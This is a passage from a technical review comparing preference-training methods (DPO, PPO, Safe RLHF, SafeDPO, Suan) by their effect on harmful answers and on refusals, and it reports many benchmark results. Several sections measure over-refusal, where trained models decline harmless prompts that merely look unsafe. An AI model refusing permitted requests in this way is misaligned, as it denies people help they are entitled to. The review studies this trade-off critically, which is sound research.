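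They also ran the only direct comparison on safety pairs among these studies. It used RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), its safety pairs cover both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it shouldn't. These are the results for Gemma-2B:

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit |
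|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | 74.1% | 68.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4) | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' choices between chatbots) | 37.7% | 33.3% |

The explicit model scored 2 to 6 points higher in all three comparisons. But the choice of data mattered far more, with about 35 points between the best and worst datasets for either kind of model. Both models trained on Chatbot Arena scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because its users tended to vote for the chatbot that did what they asked. A developer worried about crime would do better to check first that the pairs contain good refusals, and then choose which kind of reward to use.

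### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap. In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, the implicit reward model slightly outperformed the explicit one (99.3% against 98.0%) without learning to write any valid routes. This counts against the popular theory that the gap arises because an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap.

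Their own explanation is that implicit rewards lean on particular tokens. They worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some *other* answer, assuming that the network's internal representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward model the change is approximately

η × g × ⟨h(other), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩.

Here h is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a prompt and answer, the angle brackets denote a measure of how well two such lists line up, η is the step size, and g is a weight between 0 and 1. These representations tend to capture meaning, so an answer that means the same as the chosen one should gain even if the two share no words.

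For an implicit reward model, the corresponding formula compares the answers token by token, and each comparison has its own coefficient. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same. It can be negative when they differ, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1 and making "yes" more likely takes probability from other tokens. It is most likely to be negative for tokens that fit the same contexts, such as "yes" and "certainly".

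In a small experiment, researchers gave four small models statements to agree or disagree with. They trained the models to prefer a few stock agreements ending in "yes" or "sure" to stock disagreements ending in "no" or "never". Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked these answers perfectly, even on new statements. The researchers then reworded the agreements with "certainly" or "absolutely" and the disagreements with "not really" or "nope". The explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the answers were reworded.

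Real preference data gave a milder result. They trained both kinds on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on several sets of answers:

| Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
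| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Computer code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The last three rows show that explicit reward models are not always better. When models trained on general chat were tested on mathematics or code, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit one or better, by more than 20 points in one case. After training on mathematics, the implicit reward was again ahead on code, at 74.0% against 60.4%. But on mathematics problems presented in a different way, it was close to chance, at 51.5%, while the explicit model reached 98.8%.

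This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues, who found that the explicit model did better on nearly all unfamiliar data. The likely reason is that their datasets were all conversations, answers to questions or summaries, so moving between them was more like a change of wording than a move from chat to code. In one exception in their results, the implicit reward trained on Chatbot Arena beat the explicit one on RewardBench's reasoning tasks by 73.6% to 62.0%. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes do better on a new subject.

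### Harmful answers in unfamiliar words

For a model that has learned to refuse, it matters whether the new words are in the request or the answer. The experiment with stock agreements is fairly reassuring about requests, because the implicit reward stayed perfect on new statements as long as the answers were familiar. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the answers are the same as in training. Refusals are often stock phrases, so a model that has learned to prefer "I can't help with that" may apply this preference to many new requests. These results cover ordinary new prompts, though, not deliberately disguised ones.

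New words in the *harmful answer* are more worrying. Suppose the rejected letter in a training pair says that the customer's account has been suspended. DPO makes that letter less likely, but a letter about a suspicious payment would serve the fraudster equally well and might share few words with it. If the implicit reward depends heavily on the specific tokens, the second letter's probability may fall much less than the first's, or even rise. An explicit reward model would be more likely to represent the two letters as similar and give both a low score.

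None of these studies tested that prediction on harmful answers, so it's still an extrapolation from chat and mathematics. It also concerns the reward more than the finished model. If the model refuses often enough, it will rarely produce either letter, however badly the reward compares the two. I expect the weakness to matter most for requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

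### Turning a good ranking into good answers

Best-of-N sampling makes a model's behaviour follow its ranking by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the opening example, the model refuses only 5% of the time, but refusals have the highest implicit reward. With 16 independent answers, the chance that at least one is a refusal, and is therefore chosen, is 56%. With 64 answers it is 96%, but the model has to generate 64 times as much text for each request.

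Developers can also use the scores to label new pairs for another round of DPO. Lin and colleagues did this with Gemma-2B. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the pairs and 11.1% when the implicit reward was used, compared with 10.1% after one round of ordinary DPO. The test measured instruction-following, not safety, but the results suggest that labelling pairs with a better ranker also trains a better model.

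The best explicit reward models are now good at recognising refusals. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models 450 safety prompts with four answers each, one refusal and three that complied. Guessing would score 25%, and the leading models scored between 88% and 97%. Since the refusal was always the right answer, a reward model that favoured every refusal, sensible or not, would also have done very well. The leaders were separately trained reward models and language models acting as judges, so their scores aren't evidence about DPO's implicit rewards.

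A reward model's high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that RLHF will produce a well-behaved language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their newer benchmark predict success in best-of-N sampling. In RLHF, however, performance can drop significantly if the reward model and the language model come from different model families, so a developer can't simply pick the reward model with the highest score.

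## How much does preference training reduce harmful answers to plain requests?

Preference training can remove most harmful answers when its preference pairs concern harm and the starting model has had no safety training. In one experiment, direct preference optimisation (DPO) cut harmful answers to a set of unfamiliar requests from 91% to 2%. But safety scores got worse at the DPO stage for two families of open models that had already learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The paper that introduced DPO didn't report a rate of harmful answers, so it can't be used to explain this difference.

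### What the DPO paper measured

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three writing tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, a version of GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier chose the better continuation in each pair and also supplied the true reward. The researchers could therefore compare how much reward each method earned at a given distance from the reference model. DPO earned the most at every distance, even against versions of PPO that trained on the true reward.

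The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The researchers then tested both models on news articles, which were not in their preference data. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

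The third task, single-turn dialogue, is the most relevant to harm. It used about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to train Pythia-2.8B. No suitable SFT model existed, so the researchers first trained Pythia to imitate the preferred answers and then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the new answers with the preferred answers in the test data. DPO was the only method that beat the preferred answers without heavy computation. A publicly available PPO model did no better than the base model, so the researchers used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO, which DPO matched or beat.

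These data include many conversations in which crowdworkers tried to get help with something harmful. But GPT-4 was judging helpfulness, and might well rate a convincing fraudulent letter above a refusal. DPO's higher win rate is therefore compatible with more harmful answers, fewer, or the same number.

### Early evidence from RLHF

Earlier studies of RLHF measured some kinds of harm. Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT and GPT-3 text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations, then had people and an automatic classifier rate what the models wrote. When the prompt also told the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

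This makes sense because the labellers had put helpfulness first. The model became better at doing what users asked, whether they wanted respectful or abusive text, and that improvement would help a fraudster too. Toxicity is also a poor measure of help with crime, because a polite letter can defraud a pensioner without being toxic.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models directly for harmlessness, using about 42,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers compared the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. RLHF on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons raised the scores for both qualities. However, Elo scores show how likely people are to prefer one model's answers to another's. They don't measure how many of either model's answers are harmful.

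Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used both in RLHF (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). On a test of hateful statements about social groups, the largest base model produced toxic outputs 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the finished chat model. That drop combines the effects of SFT, RLHF and a further technique, in which the model learns to imitate answers it gave when its prompt contained a safety instruction.

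In another experiment, they kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the safety examples from none to about 100,000. The more safety data they used, the safer the answers became, especially the worst ones, while average helpfulness hardly changed. The scores came from Meta's own reward models, which may miss some of the same problems as the training data. Still, the training method stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the safety examples.

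### Training directly on safety pairs

*Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest improvements in a DPO study. The researchers started with Falcon 11B Instruct, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute that had been through SFT on general conversations. They then trained it with DPO and ten related methods on 47,077 pairs of answers from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with the safer answer in each pair as the chosen one.

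Their headline result is a rise in the safety score from 57.64% to 99.90%, but this figure mixes plain requests with adversarial prompts. For plain requests they used about 14,000 prompts from a benchmark called ALERT, with these shares of safe answers:

| Model | All plain requests | Criminal planning |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 64.4% | 47.4% |
| ORPO | 66.4% | 53.2% |
| SPPO | 95.1% | 91.0% |
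| NCA | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| KTO | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| DPO | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| IPO | 99.9% | 99.8% |

DPO reduced unsafe answers roughly fiftyfold, from about 36% to 0.7%, and the reduction for criminal planning was similar. Occasional errors by the automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, can't explain a change of that size. The training and test prompts come from different collections, but Alami and colleagues describe no check for prompts that appear in both. The collections probably also contain many similar requests, and a model that has learned to refuse one blunt question about stealing cars should easily refuse another.

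The judge also counts any answer without harmful content as safe, even a useless one. IPO had the highest safety score on plain requests, but it lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions from 38.7% to 27.4%, while DPO lowered it only to 37.3%. The study also warns about a loss of mathematical ability, but Falcon scored only about 1% on the maths test before this training, so it had little ability to lose.

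Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with PPO and two newer methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines a preference loss with ordinary SFT on the chosen answers and needs no reference model. All four methods started from the same LLaMA-7B model, which had already been through SFT on general instructions with no safety examples. The training data for all four was general preference data mixed with about 10,800 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF.

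The researchers tested the models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF itself and from two other collections, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. These are the shares of harmful answers:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| SFT, best of 16 answers | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
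| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

Every method reduced harmful answers on every collection, and DPO and PPO reduced them most. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose verdicts on harmful answers matched people's 98.4% of the time, though the researchers measured this on answers from four other models, most of them much larger.

The first column probably makes all the methods look safer than they are. For that test, Janiak and colleagues kept only prompts for which both answers in the dataset were marked safe, which may have removed the requests most likely to draw a harmful answer. Even the model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only a fifth of the remaining prompts.

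In the second row, nearly three quarters of the DataAdvisor answers were still harmful after best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. PPO cut this to 2% with the same reward model, so the reward model's scores were probably good enough. Best-of-16 sampling more likely fell short because the SFT model often wrote no safe answer to choose from, while PPO could make safe answers more common during training.

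DPO worked less well on a second model, Qwen2. After DPO training, Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 7% of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and 42% of the prompts in each of the other two collections. With KTO, the rates were much lower, at 2%, 17% and 16%. The researchers didn't report a PPO result for Qwen2. The best method for one model can therefore do much worse than another method on a different model, even with the same data.

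Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) also warn against relying on DPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. In their comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF and other tasks, carefully tuned PPO performed better than DPO. DPO left many unsafe answers when applied to a general SFT model whose answers differed from those in the preference pairs. It did better when they first trained the model to imitate the safe answers, and better still when they repeatedly collected and labelled new answers from the model during training. This fits the earlier mathematical result that DPO can shift probability to answers that its pairs don't cover.

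However, Janiak and colleagues also started from a general SFT model, and their DPO model beat PPO on two of the three collections. The weakness that Xu and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable. Differences in tuning may matter as much as the choice between DPO and PPO.

### Did the pairs help, or just the safety examples?

In both the Falcon and the LLaMA-7B experiments, the preference stage used safety data that the SFT stage had lacked, so the comparison with SFT doesn't show that the preferences caused the difference. SFT on the safe answers alone might have worked just as well, but neither study tested this.

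ORPO is the nearest substitute for SFT alone, because it includes ordinary SFT on the chosen answers. It was much less effective than DPO in both studies, and on Falcon it made almost no difference. This suggests that imitating safe answers isn't enough and that training the model to make rejected answers less likely helps. But ORPO's results may also reflect poor settings, so this is only weak support for DPO.

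*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compares three versions of OPT-350M, a very small model. The first was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate the chosen answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The second was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on both the chosen and the rejected answers. The third went through SFT and then DPO.

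| Model | Harmless answers to harmful prompts | Helpful answers to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scored higher than direct preference optimisation (DPO) on both measures. DPO lowered harmlessness in both comparisons, from 42% to 36% without SFT and from 48% to 44% after it. The paper's abstract states that the model trained with both was best on every measure, but in its table, SFT alone has the highest harmlessness score.

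The harmlessness results come from only 50 prompts, so each answer counts for two percentage points. The drop from the base model to DPO is three answers and the drop after SFT is two, so either could easily be chance. Pant also trained the DPO version for one pass through the data and the SFT version for two, and updated only a small set of added parameters during DPO, because of limited computing power.

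The test's design and scoring add further doubt. The prompts all contained "kill", "murder" or "rape", and the answers stopped after 50 tokens, possibly before any harmful detail appeared. A reward model scored the answers, and Pant set the cut-off for a harmful answer after looking at samples. The experiment is relevant but too small to show that SFT is safer than DPO. It does show that training on Anthropic's pairs doesn't guarantee a safe model, since even the best version failed on more than half of the harmful prompts.

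### What DPO adds after SFT

Comparisons are cleaner when developers release a model after every stage of training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1. Each went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, the same three stages as Olmo 3. The safety score below is the average of six tests, and higher is safer. The last two columns give the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality.

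| Size | Safety after SFT | Safety after DPO | Final safety | Chat after SFT | Chat after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 12.4% | 33.5% |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 26.3% | 49.6% |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 30.4% | 49.8% |

DPO lowered the safety score at all three model sizes, by 5.9, 5.4 and 2.2 points, while the models became much better at chat. The safety score averages several tests, so it isn't a rate of refusals to plain requests. At the two smaller sizes, the final Tülu models still scored more than 10 points higher on safety than Meta's own chat versions of Llama 3.1, so DPO did not leave them unsafe by the standards of the time. But that lead came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and DPO reduced it.

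A lack of safety prompts doesn't explain the fall. About 111,000 of the 939,000 SFT prompts, or roughly 12%, came from three datasets about safety and requests that a model should decline. The share was about 15% in the pool of DPO prompts.

Olmo 3, a later family from the Allen Institute, followed the same pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested its 7-billion-parameter versions on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The family has a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct branch, which answers directly. These are the shares of unsafe final answers:

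| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the base model. DPO then increased unsafe answers in both branches. The final reinforcement learning stage reduced them again on SORRY-Bench, where the Think branch ended slightly safer than after SFT. The Instruct branch ended less safe than after SFT on both tests. On AILuminate, which has 1,200 prompts, its unsafe answers rose from about 58 after SFT to about 118 in the final version. That increase is too large to be due to chance, but it includes the effects of both DPO and reinforcement learning.

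The table also doesn't show how the two branches are related. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), developers built the Instruct branch on the Think model after its SFT, then gave it a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench therefore fell from 39.0% to 8.9% in the first round and to 3.0% in the second, before any preference training.

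The recipe for Olmo 3's training data, reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), also included safety prompts at the DPO stage. One dataset of requests that a model should decline supplied 10,957 of the 2.1 million SFT examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the 150,000 DPO pairs (about 1.5%).

How the developers labelled the pairs may matter more than the pairs' topics. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, the chosen answer was the one from the larger of two models. If both models refuse to write a fraudulent letter, the pair trains Olmo 3 to word its refusals better, but if only the smaller model refuses, the pair trains it to write the letter. The great majority of pairs come from ordinary requests and reward fuller, more useful answers. A model that already refuses almost everything harmful can gain little safety from this mixture and could lose some. No published experiment confirms that this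 caused the decline in Olmo 3 or Tülu 3, but it would also explain why chat quality rose as safety fell.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) built reward models from open models saved after successive training stages. Those built after SFT performed better than those built from the base model, including at recognising safe answers. Later training stages reduced performance in every category. The main gain again came from SFT, although this study measured how well models judge answers, not what they write.

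### Why the results differ so much

How often a model gave harmful answers before preference training explains much of the variation in these results. A model that gives harmful answers to 91% of requests can improve by 91 percentage points, while Olmo 3's Instruct branch could improve by only 3 points on SORRY-Bench after SFT. Falcon and LLaMA-7B had not been trained on safety examples before preference training, so their harmful answers were easy to reduce with DPO. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 had already learned to refuse, so their results test whether DPO preserves that behaviour.

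The studies also used preferences for different purposes. PKU-SafeRLHF lets researchers use the safer answer in each pair as the preferred one, and training on those labels produced the large reductions. The preference data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 was meant to improve a general assistant. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because in both cases DPO trained the models towards the answers the labels favoured. They are also consistent with the results for Llama 2, where safety improved with more safety data, and InstructGPT, where helpfulness came first and safety hardly improved.

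Unsafe rates varied just as widely after reinforcement learning without preference pairs, even though this training wasn't designed to change them. Some versions of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on a particular skill. On SORRY-Bench, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* found unsafe rates from 10.3% for a version trained to follow precise instructions to 55.7% for one trained on general tasks. The base model's rate was 39.0%.

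The rate of harmful answers also depends on how much the test prompts differ from the training prompts, though less predictably. For LLaMA-7B, KTO's rate was about seven times as high on BeaverTails as on familiar prompts, and ORPO's was about five times as high. DPO's rate also rose on BeaverTails, but it was nearly as low on DataAdvisor as on familiar prompts. DPO did worse on BeaverTails even though that dataset comes from the same research group as the training data. A model's results on one set of unfamiliar requests therefore don't reliably predict its results on another.

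An experiment that separated these causes would use one set of safety prompts to train two copies of the same SFT model, one to imitate the safe answers and the other on the full preference pairs. It would repeat both runs several times and test the resulting models on requests from several unrelated sources. Pant's study is the closest to this design, but it used a tiny model and 50 harmful prompts.

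### Why closed models can't settle the question

The most widely used chatbots rarely comply with plain harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also tested three large commercial models and found unsafe rates of 2.5% to 4.3% on AILuminate and 3.4% to 5.5% on SORRY-Bench. Preference training may contribute to these low rates, since the models' developers are known to use it, but these figures alone don't show that it does.

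But closed models' low rates of harmful answers could come from SFT, from preference pairs, from reinforcement learning with other rewards, or from separate filters around the model. Outsiders could measure the effect of preference training only if a developer published results for the same model with that stage removed, or released the versions from before and after it. Developers of closed models don't do this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details.

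After SFT alone, Olmo 3's Instruct branch gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, slightly fewer than any of the three commercial models under the same judge. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests therefore doesn't show that a model needed preference training to reach it. However, some of the SFT examples came from GPT-4 and other OpenAI models that had been through RLHF, so Olmo 3 may have learned to refuse partly by imitating models that learned it from preferences.

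## Can a model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones?

Some models come close. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found that one, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful prompts and refused 0.80% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Preference training often fails to keep both rates low. In a comparison across eight models, DPO cut harmful answers from about 42% to 6% but raised refusals on one set of harmless prompts from 2% to 32%. This is partly because a preference label records a single choice, even when the labeller has to judge both helpfulness and safety.

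### One label for two judgements

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Of two possible answers, the complete and well-organised one is more helpful, but the one that refuses and mentions the legal risks is safer. A labeller who can mark only one as better has to decide which quality matters more, and will choose the dangerous answer if the instructions stress helpfulness. The DPO loss then makes that answer more likely relative to the refusal.

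A labeller may also prefer an unsafe answer because both answers are unsafe. If the labeller compares two fraudulent bank letters and picks the milder one, training still raises the probability of one fraudulent letter relative to the other.

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and harm separately. They started from an SFT model that gave safe answers to 45.5% of the test prompts. After DPO on the helpfulness labels, that share fell to 37.6%, even though the labels accurately recorded which response was more helpful. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset from the group that made PKU-SafeRLHF, found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label.

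Deleting the pairs with an unsafe winner helped only a little, bringing the share of safe answers to 49.8%. The deleted pairs include those in which a refusal lost to a harmful answer, which would have been very useful for safety if reversed. DPO on the harmlessness labels brought the share to 75.7%. Those labels still include pairs of two unsafe answers, which may be one reason the share wasn't higher.

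### Separate scores for help and harm

Safe RLHF collects judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A crowdworker first marks each of two answers as safe or unsafe, and a safe answer must pose no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworker then ranks the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores.

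The safe and unsafe marks supply the absolute level that rankings alone can't. Dai and colleagues add a term to the cost model's loss for each answer y:

−log σ(c(y)) if y is unsafe, and −log σ(−c(y)) if y is safe.

These terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so developers can use zero as a limit.

Ideally, the trained model would earn as much reward as possible while never giving an answer with a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Safe RLHF limits the *average* cost instead:

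average cost + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. Suppose a refusal to write the bank letter has a cost of −2 and a convincing letter has a cost of 8. With d at 0, a model that writes the letter 20% of the time meets the limit exactly, because its many refusals offset the letters. With d at 1, it can write the letter 10% of the time.

To enforce the limit d, the training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Developers therefore choose d rather than a fixed trade-off between help and harm.

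Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, through three rounds of this training. From the second round, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded to the training data. Human evaluators rated the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. In a later rerun by Kim and colleagues, a model trained with Safe RLHF gave safe answers to 89.0% of test prompts.

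However, Safe RLHF took about 25 times as long to train as SafeDPO in that rerun, and its final stage needed six networks instead of two. Constrained DPO, from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), removes the reinforcement learning. It creates a new set of preferences for each value of λ, trains on them with DPO, and adjusts λ, but it still needs the reward and cost models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text.

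### Reordering the pairs by safety

SafeDPO does without the reward and cost models as well. It needs only a helpfulness preference for each pair and a flag on each answer that marks it as safe or unsafe. Before training, it edits the pairs:

| Preferred answer | Other answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | None |
| Unsafe | Safe | Reverse the order |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop the pair |

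If a labeller preferred the fraudulent letter to a refusal, SafeDPO makes the refusal the chosen answer. If both answers are fraudulent letters, it drops the pair. If both are refusals and one also explains how to recognise fraud, the more helpful refusal remains the chosen answer. Ordinary DPO then runs on the edited pairs.

Kim and colleagues also add a safety margin, Δ, to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Writing s for the implicit reward, the loss on such a pair is

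−log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − Δ).

In ordinary DPO, the weight on a pair falls to 0.12 when the gap between the implicit rewards reaches 2. With Δ at 10, the setting in the main comparison, the weight at that gap is still above 0.999, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart for much longer.

The SafeDPO paper proves that its method has the same optimum as the strict version of the problem, in which the model may never give an unsafe answer. The proof gives every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. This makes the probability of every unsafe answer exactly zero in the formula for the best model, which finite rewards can't do. The edited pairs produce exactly the loss that the infinite penalty implies, and Δ doesn't change the optimum. The main assumption is that the reference model gives safe answers some minimum probability, which is plausible because the model can nearly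 always refuse.

The result doesn't guarantee that a trained model is safe. Reaching zero probability would require an infinite gap between the implicit rewards, which a real network never achieves. The proof also assumes the flags are correct, so it doesn't apply if labellers mark a disguised fraudulent letter as safe. When both answers to a request are unsafe, the pair contributes nothing to training, although the model may need training most on such requests.

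### What SafeDPO gains and loses

The first results column below uses the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, with a cost model as the judge. The other two use XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look unsafe, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Training | Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe answers, unsafe XSTest prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
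|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, unsafe winners removed | 49.8% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% |

On XSTest, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF but wrongly refused 23 more harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to SafeDPO's strict constraint, since Safe RLHF limits only average harmfulness and so leaves room for borderline answers. SafeDPO's margin may also contribute. When they added a margin of 10 to DPO trained on the harmlessness labels, unsafe answers on the main test fell from 23% to 6%. They describe the gains from adding the margin to other methods as modest, but this drop closes most of the gap between DPO and SafeDPO.

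People saw less difference between the two methods. Five annotators reviewed answers to 100 questions and rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the SFT model. They rated about 50% of each safety-trained model's answers helpful, compared with 87% of the SFT model's.

The automatic judges had ranked the SFT model as the least helpful of the three. The annotators had instructions to count an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the request was harmful. But GPT-4 gave 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to a detailed answer about scams, and 8 to one that declined and suggested legal ways to make money. Its helpfulness scores therefore partly measure harmlessness, which repeats the original problem with preference labels. When Kim and colleagues compared only pairs in which both answers were safe, GPT-5.1 found SafeDPO's answer more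 helpful than Safe RLHF's about 60% of the time. This is better evidence that, at least on this dataset, SafeDPO didn't become safer by writing useless answers.

### A less forceful loss

A newer comparison is much less favourable to SafeDPO. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) took eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, each from a different family. They used the base versions to avoid the effects of earlier safety training, and applied SFT on general instructions. They then trained each model on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with DPO, SafeDPO, IPO (which limits the gap between answers) and their own method, Suan.

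Suan's loss has two parts. The first is

−log σ(log p(chosen) − log p(rejected) + τ),

where p is an answer's probability under the trained model. DPO looks at how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model, while this term looks at which answer is more probable now. Suppose the reference model refuses to write the bank letter 1% of the time and writes it 90% of the time. With DPO's β at 0.1 and Suan's τ at 1, the weights on the pair change as follows:

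| Refuses | Writes the letter | Weight in DPO | Weight in Suan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Suan's training updates are strongest while the model still prefers the letter and shrink almost to nothing once it reliably refuses. DPO's updates remain at about two thirds of their original strength. Cherednichenko and Klypa argue that this continued training on pairs the model already ranks correctly leads to over-refusal. The constant τ makes Suan's updates weaken sooner, which is the opposite of what Δ does in SafeDPO.

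The second part, multiplied by β, is a penalty on each of the two answers:

log cosh(½ log(p(y)/p₀(y))).

The penalty is zero when the trained model and the reference model give the answer the same probability, and it grows as the probability moves in either direction. It therefore resists likelihood displacement, in which even the preferred answer becomes less likely during training. The penalty's influence on training has an upper limit, so it can't easily outweigh the first part of the loss.

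Differences in response length could be a weakness for Suan. If a short refusal starts out more probable than a long harmful answer, Suan will treat the pair as already correct and learn little from it, even if the model rarely refuses.

### The results on eight models

The four harm tests below give attack success rates. XSTest and OR-Bench, a larger benchmark of the same kind, give the share of harmless prompts refused. The last column averages three tests of general answer quality, which another language model scored from 1 to 5. All figures are averages over the eight models.

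| Training | Malicious Instruct | HarmBench | AdvBench | SORRY-Bench | XSTest refused | OR-Bench refused | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.7% | 39.6% | 42.6% | 39.3% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 9.7% | 4.8% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
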